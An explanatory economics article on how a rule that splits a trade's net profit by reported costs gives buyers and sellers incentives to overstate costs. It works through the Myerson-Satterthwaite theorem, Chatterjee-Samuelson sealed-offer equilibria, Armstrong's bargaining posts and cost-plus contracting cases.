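# Splitting a trade's net profit by reported costs: why both sides overstate and worthwhile trades are lost

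## The trade and the rule that splits its net profit

Bilateral trade, with one seller, one buyer and one item, is the smallest market that economists study. Its study is part of mechanism design, the branch of economic theory concerned with rules that turn people's reports into decisions and payments. *Tighter Bounds for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (2026) introduces it as the basic setting in which private information can keep people from realizing all the possible gains. Each side knows something about its own position that the other does not, and whether they should trade depends on what both of them know. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that in general no voluntary rule can make every worthwhile trade happen without outside money. This problem already arises under a natural, fair-seeming rule in which each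 side recovers its cost and the two share the remaining profit equally.

### A trade with two hidden costs

Suppose a buyer can turn a seller's item into something worth $V = 100$, and both sides know this figure. The seller's cost of supplying the item is $c_S$. The buyer also has a cost, $c_B$, perhaps for finishing or shipping the item. Each side knows its own cost but not the other's. If they trade, their combined net profit, which economists also call the gains from trade, is $V - c_S - c_B$. The trade is worth making when this number is positive.

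This problem arises within large companies when one division makes a component that another builds into a product, and head office has to decide whether the component should change hands and at what "transfer price". *Bilateral Bargaining Approaching Certainty Under the Split the Difference Mechanism* (1989) models the divisions as profit centres that each send headquarters a bid based on their own cost or benefit. A fixed procedure then turns the two bids into a decision. Head office cannot simply look up the supplier's costs and the customer's benefits, and *The Sealed-Bid Mechanism for Bargaining with Incomplete Information* notes that the participants typically do not know them equally well.

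The net-profit split rule deals with this by relying on reports. The seller reports a cost $r_S$ and the buyer reports a cost $r_B$, each without seeing the other's report, and either report may differ from the true cost. If $r_S + r_B$ exceeds $V$, there is no trade and no money changes hands. If $r_S + r_B \le V$, the trade goes ahead, each party recovers its reported cost, and each receives half of what remains, $V - r_S - r_B$. The seller's receipts are therefore

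$$r_S + \frac{V - r_S - r_B}{2} = \frac{V + r_S - r_B}{2}.$$

A single payment of this size from the buyer to the seller is enough to carry out the whole rule. The buyer starts with the 100 that the item yields, hands over the payment, and keeps

$$V - \frac{V + r_S - r_B}{2} = r_B + \frac{V - r_S - r_B}{2},$$

which is the buyer's own reported cost plus the same half share.

### What happens with honest reports

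If a seller with $c_S = 30$ and a buyer with $c_B = 40$ both report their true costs, the reports add up to 70, so the trade goes ahead with a net profit of $100 - 70 = 30$. The buyer pays the seller $(100 + 30 - 40)/2 = 45$. The seller earns $45 - 30 = 15$, and the buyer earns $100 - 45 - 40 = 15$.

Other pairs of costs work in the same way:

| Seller's cost | Buyer's cost | Net profit from trading | Payment to seller | Each party earns |
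|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | 30 | 45 | 15 |
| 60 | 10 | 30 | 75 | 15 |
| 10 | 20 | 70 | 45 | 35 |
| 45 | 50 | 5 | 47.5 | 2.5 |
| 70 | 50 | −20 | no trade | 0 |

The first two rows have the same net profit but very different payments, because in the second row the seller bears most of the cost and the payment has to make up for that. So the rule gives the parties equal profits but generally unequal shares of the 100.

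With honest reports the rule is also efficient, because trade happens exactly when the true net profit is positive. The test $r_S + r_B \le V$ becomes $c_S + c_B \le V$. (If the costs add up to exactly $V$, the trade happens but creates nothing, so it doesn't matter whether it takes place.) The seller gains the payment $t$ minus $c_S$, and the buyer gains $V - t - c_B$, so together they gain $V - c_S - c_B$ whatever the payment is. The payment only moves profit from one side to the other, and efficiency depends only on whether the trade takes place.

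A party that reports its true cost never loses money, even if the other party misreports. If the seller is honest, its profit from any trade is $(V - c_S - r_B)/2$, and the rule permits a trade only when this profit is zero or more. The same holds for an honest buyer. The other party's misreport can still reduce the honest party's profit or prevent the trade.

If both parties reported their costs truthfully, the rule would carry out every trade worth making and no others. But each party has an interest in overstating its cost, because doing so gets it better terms whenever the trade still goes through. Worthwhile trades are lost because of these overstatements, not because the profit is split equally.

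### The same rule in terms of cost and value

Most of the literature describes the problem with one value and one cost, while the example has two costs. The two descriptions match if the buyer's value is measured after subtracting the buyer's own cost, so that $v = V - c_B$, which is $100 - 40 = 60$ in the example. The net profit $V - c_S - c_B$ then equals $v - c_S$, or $60 - 30 = 30$ as before, and a trade is worth making when the buyer's value $v$ exceeds the seller's cost $c_S$.

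The buyer's report translates too. To report a cost of $r_B$ is to report a value of $V - r_B$, and the payment becomes

$$\frac{V + r_S - r_B}{2} = \frac{r_S + (V - r_B)}{2},$$

the midpoint between the seller's reported cost and the buyer's reported value. Halfway between 30 and 60 is 45. A buyer who claims a cost of 50 when the truth is 40 has claimed a value of 50 when the truth is 60, so overstating the cost and understating the value are the same act. This is why textbooks describe sellers who talk their costs up and buyers who talk their values down, as though the two sides misbehaved in opposite ways. In the language of two costs they do the same thing. Each exaggerates what the deal costs it.

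Accountants use the same arithmetic. *Transfer pricing*, a guide from the accountancy body ACCA, sets the lowest acceptable transfer price at the supplying division's marginal cost and the highest at the receiving division's net marginal revenue, the revenue left after its own further costs. In its example, the supplying division's variable cost is 18 dollars and the receiving division's is 10. If the final product sold for only 25 dollars, the receiving division could pay at most 15 and the supplying division would need at least 18, so no price would suit both. The divisions would be right not to trade, because the company would lose 3 dollars on every unit.

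The split rule has a long history in its cost-and-value form. In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983), Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed a game in which a buyer and seller submit sealed offers that determine whether the item is sold and at what price. In the version that Myerson and Satterthwaite discuss, the price is the average of the two offers. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on the 2007 economics award uses the example of a piano that Erika owns and Peter may want. If both announced their true valuations, a price halfway between them would realize every gain from trade.

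Roger Myerson shared that award, and his prize lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson, 2007), contains an example that fits the two-cost version exactly. An object is worth either 0 or 80 dollars to the seller and either 100 or 20 dollars to the buyer, with each possibility equally likely. With $V = 100$, the buyer's values correspond to costs of 0 and 80, so each party has either a low cost of 0 or a high cost of 80. A mediator recommends a price halfway between the two values whenever the buyer's is higher. The price is 50 if both costs are low, 90 if only the seller's is high, and 10 if only the buyer's is high. In the last two cases, each party makes a profit of 10. If both costs are high, they total 160, which exceeds $V$, so there should be no trade. If both parties report honestly, the plan achieves every beneficial trade, and trade occurs with probability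 3/4. Myerson granted that the plan might seem fair, but showed that honest reporting by both traders is not an equilibrium.

### The terms of the theory

Private information is what one party knows and the other cannot observe. In this example it is the costs $c_S$ and $c_B$, while the gross value of 100 is common knowledge. Each cost concerns only the party that knows it. The textbook chapter *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* contrasts this with the "lemons" problem, in which a seller knows about defects that the buyer would care about. Making the quality of the goods public can ease a lemons problem. Here the buyer already knows exactly what it can do with the item, which has no defects, and trade can still fail.

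A party that cannot observe the other's cost still has beliefs about it, and the probability distribution that describes them is called a prior. Suppose the seller thinks that $c_B$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. A seller with a cost of 30 then sees a 70 percent chance that the trade is worth making, because it is worth making whenever $c_B$ is below 70. Myerson and Satterthwaite assume that the two costs are independent, so the seller learns nothing about the buyer's cost from its own. This excludes cases where something affects both costs, as a rise in fuel prices could. *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (2026) drops this assumption and allows correlated values. Myerson and Satterthwaite also assume that the parties are risk-neutral, meaning that each cares only about its expected profit, so a sure 10 is as good as an even chance of 20 or nothing.

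Efficiency has several meanings when information is private. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983) compares six, which differ in when people's welfare is judged and whether incentives are taken into account. The definition given earlier, that trade happens exactly when the true net profit is positive, is demanding because it judges the outcome as if both costs were known. If a seller with a cost of 45 and a buyer with a cost of 50 fail to trade, the outcome is inefficient, even though only 5 is at stake.

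Budget balance means that the buyer's payment covers what the seller receives, with no outside money. In the worked case the buyer pays 45 and the seller receives 45. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which the two sums match for every pair of reports, from a weak form, in which the buyer's expected payment at least equals the seller's expected receipts. The split rule meets the strong form by construction. Liu and colleagues prove that for independent priors the weak form makes no additional pattern of trade possible, even though it lets a surplus at some reports cover a deficit at others. Their result holds when honesty and participation need to benefit each side only on average.

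The participation constraint, or individual rationality, requires that no party that knows its own cost expects to lose by taking part. Under the prior above, if both sides are honest, the seller with a cost of 30 earns $(70 - c_B)/2$ when $c_B$ is below 70. This happens 70 percent of the time and earns the seller 17.5 on average, so the seller expects 12.25 from the rule, against nothing from staying away. A party could pass this test and still lose money against some opponents. *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* imposes a stricter version that rules this out by requiring a non-negative result for every pair of values, without averaging over the other party's. The split rule satisfies this version too when both parties are honest.

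The remaining term is incentive compatibility. According to Ledyard's *Incentive Compatibility* (1989), the economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced it in 1972 to describe procedures whose participants would not gain by breaking the rules. Ledyard notes that it is often fairly easy to devise a procedure, such as equal division, that works if everyone follows it. The harder question is whether people have reason to follow it. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to the prize that Hurwicz shared with Myerson and Eric Maskin, starts from the assumption that people report truthfully only when it serves them.

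A rule based on reported costs is incentive compatible if an honest report is each party's best choice. In the dominant-strategy version, honesty must be best whatever the other party reports. In the weaker Bayesian version, honesty must be best on average, given the prior, when the other party is honest. A crude rule can satisfy both versions by fixing the payment at 45 in advance and letting each party accept or refuse. Neither party can then gain by misstating its cost, because no report changes the payment. But a seller with a cost of 50 would refuse to trade with a buyer with a cost of 10, losing a net profit of 40. The split rule would make that trade at a payment of 70 if both were honest. It can do so because its payment depends on the reports, but this also lets a party gain by misstating its cost, so the rule fails both versions. Under the prior above, a seller with a cost of 30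 who faces an honest buyer does better on average by reporting somewhat more than 30.

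## What one party gains by overstating its cost

A party that adds one unit to its reported cost is reimbursed for that unit. The profit left to divide falls by one unit, so each party's share falls by half a unit. The party that overstated its cost therefore gains half a unit, and the other party loses half a unit.

This goes on for as long as the trade survives. Once $r_S + r_B$ exceeds $V$, the party that overstated forfeits its whole profit, including what it would have earned by being honest. With $V = 100$ and true costs of 30 and 40, the possibilities look like this:

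| Seller reports | Buyer reports | Payment | Seller earns | Buyer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | 45 | 15 | 15 |
| 50 | 40 | 55 | 25 | 5 |
| 60 | 40 | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| 61 | 40 | no trade | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 50 | 45 | 15 | 15 |
| 50 | 60 | no trade | 0 | 0 |

A seller who adds 20 to its cost and reports 50 to an honest buyer earns 25 instead of 15 and leaves the buyer 5. A buyer facing an honest seller could also gain 10 by adding 20. If both add 10, the payment stays at 45 and each still earns 15. But if both add 20, the reports total 110, the trade fails, and they lose the net profit of 30.

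Neither party has a reason to understate its cost. A seller that reports less than its true cost gives up half the difference on every trade it would have made anyway, and it loses money on the extra trades it makes.

### When each party knows the other's cost

Suppose the seller knows that the buyer's cost is 40 and expects the buyer to report it truthfully. The seller's best reply is to report 60, which gives the seller the entire profit. In general, the best reply to a report of $r_B$ is $V - r_B$, as long as that is at least the seller's true cost.

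The buyer can reason in the same way. If the seller expects the buyer to report 70, the best the seller can do is report 30 and earn nothing. Any pair of reports that adds up to 100, with neither below the true cost, is therefore an equilibrium, since each report is a best reply to the other. At such a pair the payment equals $r_S$, so each party's profit is the amount by which it overstated its cost. Reports of 45 and 55 give each party 15, while reports of 60 and 40 give the seller 30 and the buyer nothing. Every one of these equilibria realizes the full profit of 30, even though both parties may overstate their costs heavily.

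This resembles a game John Nash introduced in 1953, in which two bargainers simultaneously name the payoffs they want. They receive those payoffs if the demands are compatible, and otherwise get what they would have had without a deal. According to the lecture notes *Behavioural Economics*, Nash's game has a continuum of efficient equilibria and a continuum of inefficient ones in which the players randomize.

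Trades can also be lost here when the parties randomize. Suppose each party adds 10 to its cost two-thirds of the time and 20 the rest of the time. Against such an opponent, adding 10 always secures the trade and earns 13.3 on average. Adding 20 earns 20 two-thirds of the time and nothing otherwise, which also averages 13.3. No other report does better, so this is an equilibrium. One time in nine, both parties add 20 and the trade fails. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2005), in *Mixed Equilibria in Simultaneous-Offers Bargaining*, trace the inefficiency of such equilibria to a failure of coordination. The parties can also reach a stand-off, as when both report 90 and neither can rescue the trade alone without taking a loss.

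So when costs are known, a trade is not guaranteed, but every worthwhile trade can still happen. Nash also argued for one equilibrium in particular. According to Kıbrıs (2008), *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, Nash assumed that incompatible demands had some chance of being met, and showed that as this chance shrinks to zero, the equilibrium approaches the outcome that maximizes the product of the two gains. With 30 to divide, each side gets 15.

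### When the other party's cost is uncertain

A seller who knows the buyer's cost can overstate their own cost up to the highest figure at which the trade still goes ahead. Without that knowledge, the seller has to guess the figure and will sometimes exceed it, so worthwhile trades are lost even when nobody randomizes or miscoordinates.

Suppose a seller has a cost of 30 and thinks an honest buyer's cost is equally likely to be 40 or 64. Both trades are worthwhile, with net profits of 30 and 6. An honest seller would earn half the profit, 15 or 3, for an average of 9. Reporting a cost of 36 still allows both trades and raises the seller's average to 12. Reporting 60 prevents the trade with the high-cost buyer but earns the seller the full 30 from the low-cost buyer, for an average of 15. The seller therefore does best by reporting 60, and half the time a trade worth 6 doesn't happen.

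The standard version of the calculation sets $V = 1$ and spreads the honest opponent's cost $y$ evenly over the interval from 0 to 1. A party with cost $c$ that reports $r$ trades whenever $y \le 1 - r$, and its expected profit is

$$U(r) = \int_0^{1-r}\left(\frac{1 + r - y}{2} - c\right)dy = \frac{(1-r)(1 + 3r - 4c)}{4}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best report,

$$r = \frac{1 + 2c}{3}.$$

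The party earns $(1-c)^2/4$ on average if it reports honestly and $(1-c)^2/3$, a third more, if it makes its best report. The best report also cuts the chance of trade by a third, from $1 - c$ to $\tfrac{2}{3}(1-c)$.

Raising the report $r$ by a small amount $\delta$ earns the party an extra $\delta/2$ whenever the trade still goes through, which has probability $1 - r$. It also prevents the trade with probability $\delta$. In the trades it prevents, the payment would have been $r$, so the party loses the $r - c$ it would have earned. The best report balances these two effects, so $(1-r)/2 = r - c$.

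At an honest report, $r - c$ is zero. The first bit of overstatement therefore puts at risk only trades from which the party would have earned almost nothing, while it improves the terms of all the others. This doesn't depend on the uniform prior. If $F(x)$ is the probability that the opponent's cost is at most $x$, and $f$ is the corresponding density, the balance becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}F(V - r) = (r - c)\,f(V - r),$$

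and with any such prior some overstatement pays whenever an honest party would have a chance of trading. The prior only determines how much.

With $V = 100$, a seller whose cost is 30 maximizes its expected profit by reporting 53.3. This overstatement reduces the chance of a trade from 70 percent to 47 percent. It raises the seller's expected profit from 12.25 to 16.3 but lowers the honest buyer's from 12.25 to 5.4, so their combined expected profit falls from 24.5 to 21.8.

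Overstating loses the less profitable trades. This seller overstates by 23.3, so any trade with a true net profit below 23.3 fails, while a buyer with a cost of 40 still trades and earns 3.3. A party with cost $c$ overstates by $(1-c)/3$. Low-cost parties overstate the most because they have the most profitable trades on which to improve their terms, and a party whose cost is close to 1 reports it almost exactly. This assumes the other party reports honestly. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* covers the case where both sides shade their offers.

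### Dividing the profit unequally

An obvious response is to change the shares. Suppose a party receives a fraction $k$ of the remaining profit instead of half. It still recovers each unit of overstatement in full, but now gives up $k$ units of its share, so it gains $1 - k$. Under the uniform prior the best report becomes

$$r = \frac{1 - k + c}{2 - k},$$

which reduces to $(1+2c)/3$ when $k$ is one half. For a seller with a cost of 30, $V = 100$ and an honest buyer, the results are:

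| Seller's share of profit | Gain per unit overstated | Best report | Chance of trade | Expected profit if honest | Expected profit at best report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 65 | 35% | 0 | 12.3 |
| 1/4 | 3/4 | 60 | 40% | 6.1 | 14.0 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 53.3 | 47% | 12.3 | 16.3 |
| 3/4 | 1/4 | 44 | 56% | 18.4 | 19.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 30 | 70% | 24.5 | 24.5 |

A party with no share of the profit has the strongest reason to overstate. It is paid only its reported cost, so it can gain only by overstating that cost, and its report is in effect a take-it-or-leave-it price. A party that receives all the profit has no reason to overstate, because its report does not affect its payment.

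Satterthwaite and Williams (1989), in *The Rate of Convergence to Efficiency in the Buyer's Bid Double Auction*, study a market that works this way. With one buyer and one seller, the buyer's bid sets the price, so the seller gets all of the reported profit. They show that honesty is a dominant strategy for sellers, since a seller's offer can affect whether the seller trades but never the price. Buyers, however, bid less than the item is worth to them, so some worthwhile trades still fail. Their companion article, *Bilateral trade with the sealed bid k-double auction* (1989), covers every split that gives both sides a share of the reported profit. They prove that for a class of beliefs the game has many equilibria, and that these equilibria are inefficient for almost all of those beliefs.

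If the seller's share of the net profit is $k$, the buyer's is $1 - k$. The seller then gains $1 - k$ for each unit by which it overstates its cost, and the buyer gains $k$. These gains always add up to 1, so changing the shares shifts the incentive to overstate from one party to the other without reducing the total. Removing the incentive for both would mean giving each party the whole profit, which requires outside money.

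More elaborate pricing doesn't help either, at least if honesty must be each side's best choice whatever the other reports. *SBBA* (2016), an article on auction design, gives a short argument that covers any rule that makes every worthwhile trade at a definite price and never imposes a loss on an honest party. Suppose the price is 45 and the buyer's value is 60. The seller can claim a cost of 52.5, halfway between them. The trade would still be worthwhile at that cost, so the rule has to make it, and has to pay at least 52.5 so that a seller who really had that cost wouldn't lose money. The lie therefore gains the seller at least 7.5. Only a price of 60 would remove the seller's incentive to lie, and at that price the buyer gains by understating its value. Excluding rules under which honesty is best only on average requires Myerson and Satterthwaite's longer proof.

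### Armstrong's argument about bargaining in general

Stuart Armstrong argued on the forum LessWrong that the problem extends well beyond splitting money. *In the Pareto world liars prosper* is about bargaining solutions, which are rules that choose an outcome based on each party's reported utilities (numbers for how much it values each possible outcome). It assumes that the rule is Pareto-optimal, meaning it picks an outcome that can't be improved for one party without hurting the other, and that the rule treats the parties alike when their situations are symmetric. The parties may also settle on a lottery between outcomes.

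The proof compares two bargaining problems between players x and y. In one, the options are worth (0, 1), (1, 0), (0.95, 0.95), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.55, 0.55), with x's utility written first. By symmetry, the rule must choose (0.95, 0.95). Now suppose y claims that this option is worth only 0.4 to y. On the reported utilities, the Pareto-optimal outcomes form a line from (0, 1) to (1, 0) that bends at (0.95, 0.4). If the rule chooses a point above the bend, y gains by lying, because y's true utility is then a mixture of 1 and 0.95. To prevent this, the rule must choose the bend or a point below it.

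The other problem has options worth (0, 1), (1, 0), (0.55, 0.55), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), and an honest x would get 0.55. Suppose x claims that the last two options are worth 0.6 and 0.95 to x. The reported numbers then match those that y's lie produced, so the rule must again choose the bend or a point below it. Every such point is really worth at least 0.6 to x. So at least one of the two lies must benefit the party who tells it.

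That is only an existence proof, as Armstrong acknowledged, and it does not show how much a liar can gain. In *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, Armstrong (2013) concluded that the problem is about as bad as it can be for the best-known solutions. A liar who knows everyone's preferences can force any outcome that beats the default for both sides by claiming to dislike all the alternatives. Setting the default independently of the reports does not prevent this. *Lying in negotiations* extends this to every bargaining solution. A liar can get any outcome that the rule would select for some possible partner by pretending to be that partner.

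The split rule fits this description because the seller in the example can obtain any payment from 30 to 60 from an honest buyer by reporting a cost from 0 to 60. That range covers every payment both sides could accept. Armstrong also noted that if both parties lie in this way, they usually reach no deal, as when each adds 20 to its cost.

The harm done by the general version depends on how many outcomes the rule leaves open. If a coin toss decides which party dictates the outcome, neither party gains by lying, because only a true claim is useful. Armstrong suspected that variants of this rule are the only bargaining solutions that lying cannot exploit, and that they lose much of the gain from trade. The fixed payment of 45 described earlier also makes lying useless, but it falls outside the class he considered because it sets a price in advance rather than working from utilities alone.

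One reader of the posts asked whether the liar has to know the other player's utilities, recalling that in cake-cutting a liar who misjudges them can end up worse off. The reply was that the liar must know both the utilities and the available options. Another reader noted that the liar has to be believed. A third doubted that y's lie would work, since a neutral rule might just pick (0.6, 0.6). Armstrong answered that a lottery between two other options gives each player about 0.61 on the reported numbers and is really worth about 0.97 to y.

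One commenter called the result a special case of the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem and said it was not new. The first claim is only loosely true, because Armstrong's liar knows the other side's preferences, while the theorem concerns parties who don't. The theorem also rules out honesty even when honesty only has to be the best choice on average. Armstrong left open whether lying is still rational against an opponent whose preferences are unknown. The uniform example shows that it is under the split rule, although the liar then gains a third more profit on average instead of taking everything.

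As the commenter said, economists had studied such lies long before. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, analysed a game in which two people dividing several goods each choose which utility function to report. Kıbrıs surveys this work and gives an example in which the European Union and a country that wants to join it negotiate a tariff. The country prefers a higher tariff, and bargaining solutions tend to penalize the party that is more afraid of the talks failing. When the Union claims to be risk-neutral, the tariff is one third if the country admits to being risk-averse and one half if it pretends to be risk-neutral too.

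In that example both sides exaggerate their boldness and still reach a deal. Everyone knows that any deal is better than none, so their reports affect only the terms. Under the split rule, the reports also determine whether the trade happens, so exaggeration by both sides can prevent it.

### Cost-plus contracts

Some governments pay contractors according to their costs. Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer reimburses whatever the work turns out to cost and adds a profit. According to EBSCO's *U.S. Government Begins Using Cost-Plus Contracts*, the US Navy used this arrangement in 1914 for experimental gunnery projects whose costs were hard to estimate, and it also appeals in wartime, when wages and material prices are unpredictable.

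A contractor whose profit is a percentage of its cost earns more by spending more. At 10 percent, it gets back 1.10 dollars for each extra dollar it spends. *War Economy*, a history of New Zealand's wartime economy, describes such contracts as an incentive to inefficiency and to "spinning out the job". Unlike an overstated cost under the split rule, the extra cost here may be real, so labour and materials are wasted even though the work gets done. The higher cost also can't lose the contractor the deal, because the buyer has already agreed to pay.

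The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Muschany v. United States* (1945) on that last point. The War Department had hired an agent to find land for a munitions plant in Missouri, for a commission of 5 percent of the purchase price. The government argued that these purchases broke Congress's 1940 ban on cost-plus-a-percentage-of-cost contracts. The Court disagreed. It said such contracts are harmful because they create an incentive to inflate future costs that the government is already bound to pay, whereas here the government could see each price and refuse it.

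A buyer's right to refuse restrains overstatement only if the buyer uses it with some care. The Muschanys paid 1,000 dollars for their land in 1939, improved it, and later agreed to sell it to the government for 4,500. The government's witnesses later valued it at 1,972 on average, while the sellers' witnesses put it slightly above the agreed price. Justice Black, dissenting, pointed out that the government had accepted the offer within four days without a separate appraisal.

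The FAR's *16.102 Policies* (2026), part of the US purchasing regulations, still bans percentage contracts. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has applied the ban to a contract whose percentage fell as costs rose. The fee dropped at some points on the scale but rose overall, so the contractor still had a reason to push costs up. A fixed fee is legal and removes the reward for spending more, but a contractor would still profit by billing for costs it never incurred.

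Some First World War shipbuilding contracts came much closer to the split rule. In *United States v. Bethlehem Steel Corporation*, which reached the U.S. Supreme Court, the government had agreed to pay Bethlehem's shipbuilding company its actual costs, a fixed profit based on an agreed estimate, and half of any saving below that estimate. The company therefore gained 50 cents for each dollar it cut from its costs or added to the estimate beforehand. According to the figures in the case, the actual base cost was about 93 million dollars and the total bonus was more than 13 million, so the ships must have cost at least 26 million less than estimated. Efficient work and generous estimates would both produce that gap, so it is impossible to determine from the totals how much was due to each. Another government contract, in a case before Judge Booth, set the bonus at 25 percent of the saving,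 which halves the reward for both padding the estimate and making real savings.

Household repairs raise the same problem on a smaller scale. *Pricing Novel Goods* (Giovannoni and Hinnosaar, 2024) describes a customer who wants a plumber or electrician to start at once and agrees to cover the costs and fees up to a limit. The work can then begin before anyone knows what is wrong, but the contractor learns something about what the customer would pay. If the limit is 500 dollars and the job costs 300, the contractor, like the seller who knows the buyer's cost, can report 500 without risking the job.

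## What happens when both parties overstate

If each party expects the other to report honestly, a seller with a cost of 30 does best by reporting 53.3, and a buyer with a cost of 40 does best by reporting 60. The reports total 113.3, so the trade fails and the parties lose a net profit of 30. If every party reasoned like this, only trades with a net profit of at least 50 would go through. With costs spread evenly between 0 and 100, that would happen one time in eight, and the parties would realize only half the gains that honest reports would bring.

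Each party exaggerates while wrongly expecting the other to report honestly. A seller who expected the buyer to exaggerate would report a different cost, and the buyer would then have to adjust for that. These adjustments stop at a Bayesian equilibrium, where each party's reporting strategy is the best reply to the other's. Because neither party knows the other's cost, a strategy must specify what a party would report for every cost it might have.

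### The sealed-offer game

Chatterjee and Samuelson worked out such an equilibrium in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*. In their game, the buyer and seller trade if the buyer's sealed bid is at least as high as the seller's sealed ask. The price is a weighted average of the two offers, with any fixed weights. Equal weights put the price at the midpoint.

Trading at the midpoint of the ask and the bid is equivalent to the net-profit split rule, because the ask is a reported cost $r_S$ and the bid is a reported value $V - r_B$. The two rules therefore have the same equilibria. Describing both sides by their costs is useful because, when the priors are alike, the seller and the buyer face the same problem and one calculation covers both.

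### Deriving the linear equilibrium

Let $V = 1$ and let both costs be independent and uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. Suppose the seller expects the buyer to follow a linear schedule, $r_B = a + b\,c_B$, with $b$ positive. A seller who reports $r$ then trades whenever the buyer's cost is at most $(1 - r - a)/b$. For a seller with cost $c$, the expected profit is

$$U(r) = \int_0^{(1-r-a)/b}\left(\frac{1 + r - a - b\,y}{2} - c\right)dy,$$

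and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1 - r - a}{b} = \frac{r - c}{b}.$$

As before, the best report balances better terms on the surviving trades against the profit lost on the trades that a higher report would prevent. The buyer's slope $b$ appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

$$r = \frac{1 - a}{3} + \frac{2c}{3}.$$

So the best reply to any linear schedule is itself linear, with a slope of 2/3. With $a = 0$ and $b = 1$ the buyer is honest, and the formula reduces to the earlier best report, $(1 + 2c)/3$. The buyer's problem has the same form, so each party's starting figure must be a third of one minus the other's. Only $a = 1/4$ for both satisfies this, and the equilibrium schedule is

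$$r(c) = \frac{2c}{3} + \frac{1}{4}.$$

When both parties overstate, a party with cost $c$ overstates it by $1/4 - c/3$, which is 1/12 less than it would against an honest opponent. The opponent's exaggeration makes trade less likely, so there are fewer trades on which to collect a better price, and a party that expects exaggeration therefore exaggerates less itself. Some worthwhile trades are still lost.

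The overstatement shrinks as the cost rises and reaches zero at a cost of 3/4. Nobody reports less than 1/4, so a party that reports more than 3/4 cannot trade with anyone. A party whose cost is above 3/4 could trade only by reporting less than its cost, and it would then lose money. It therefore stays out and misses some worthwhile trades. A seller with a cost of 0.8, for instance, could profitably supply any buyer whose cost is below 0.2.

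When a party's cost is above 3/4, the formula gives a report below the true cost. Liang's *Auction Theory and Mechanism Design* gives the example of a seller with a cost of 1, who would ask only 11/12. This does no harm, because no buyer bids that much. A party with a cost this high could equally well report the true cost or any other figure that rules out a trade.

Chatterjee and Samuelson's original formulas use the buyer's value $v$ in place of the buyer's cost. The seller asks $2c/3 + 1/4$, as above, and the buyer bids $2v/3 + 1/12$. To convert the bid into a reported cost, subtract it from 1 and substitute $v = 1 - c_B$:

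$$1 - \frac{2(1 - c_B)}{3} - \frac{1}{12} = \frac{2c_B}{3} + \frac{1}{4}.$$

The seller and the buyer exaggerate according to the same schedule, although the added constants, 1/4 and 1/12, make the seller appear to exaggerate more.

### The trades that fail

Adding the two equilibrium reports gives $\tfrac{2}{3}(c_S + c_B) + \tfrac{1}{2}$. This is at most 1 exactly when

$$c_S + c_B \le \tfrac{3}{4}.$$

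Every trade with a net profit of at least 1/4 therefore goes through, and every trade worth less than that fails. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Static Applications with Incomplete Information* attributes the lost gains to the parties not knowing that the gains exist.

The pairs of costs that lead to trade form a right triangle with two sides of length 3/4. Its area, $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{3}{4}\cdot\tfrac{3}{4} = 9/32$, is the chance of a trade. Honest reports would lead to trade half the time. To find the expected gains, write $s$ for the sum of the costs. Its density is $s$ when $s$ is below 1, and a trade is worth $1 - s$, so the equilibrium yields

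$$\int_0^{3/4} (1 - s)\,s\,ds = \frac{9}{64} \approx 0.141.$$

Running the same integral up to 1 gives 1/6, the expected gains under honest reporting, so the equilibrium captures 27/32 of the possible gains, or 84.4 percent. However, 7 in 16 worthwhile trades fail, or almost 44 percent. This is much larger than the share of gains lost because the rule loses only the least profitable trades. With $V = 100$, the average worth is 50 for trades that go through and 11.9 for worthwhile trades that fail.

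At that scale each party reports 25 plus two-thirds of its cost, and some individual cases look like this:

| Seller's cost | Buyer's cost | Net profit | Seller reports | Buyer reports | Payment | Seller earns | Buyer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | 30 | 45 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 16.7 | 13.3 |
| 10 | 60 | 30 | 31.7 | 65 | 33.3 | 23.3 | 6.7 |
| 45 | 40 | 15 | 55 | 51.7 | no trade | 0 | 0 |
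| 70 | 10 | 20 | 71.7 | 31.7 | no trade | 0 | 0 |

The seller with a cost of 30 and the buyer with a cost of 40 still trade, but at a price of 46.7 rather than the 45 that honest reports would give. If the seller's cost is 45, the parties forgo a trade worth 15.

Overstating loses some trades, and the table shows that it also makes the split unequal, though equal division is what made the rule look fair. The rule still divides the reported profit in half, but each party also keeps the amount it overstated, and the party with the lower cost overstates more. That party earns more than the other by a third of the difference between their costs. If the seller's cost is 10 and the buyer's is 60, the seller earns 23.3 and the buyer 6.7, instead of the intended 15 each.

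### Who loses from mutual exaggeration

In this equilibrium a party with a cost $c$ below 3/4 expects to earn $\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{3}{4} - c\right)^2$. For a seller with a cost of 30 and $V = 100$, the possibilities compare as follows:

| Seller | Buyer | Seller's report | Chance of trade | Seller's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 30 | 70% | 12.3 |
| Best reply to honesty | Honest | 53.3 | 47% | 16.3 |
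| Honest | Equilibrium schedule | 30 | 67.5% | 7.6 |
| Equilibrium schedule | Equilibrium schedule | 45 | 45% | 10.1 |

This resembles a prisoner's dilemma. The seller is better off when both parties are honest than when both exaggerate, but whatever the buyer does, the seller does better by exaggerating. If only the seller stops exaggerating, the seller's payoff drops from 10.1 to 7.6.

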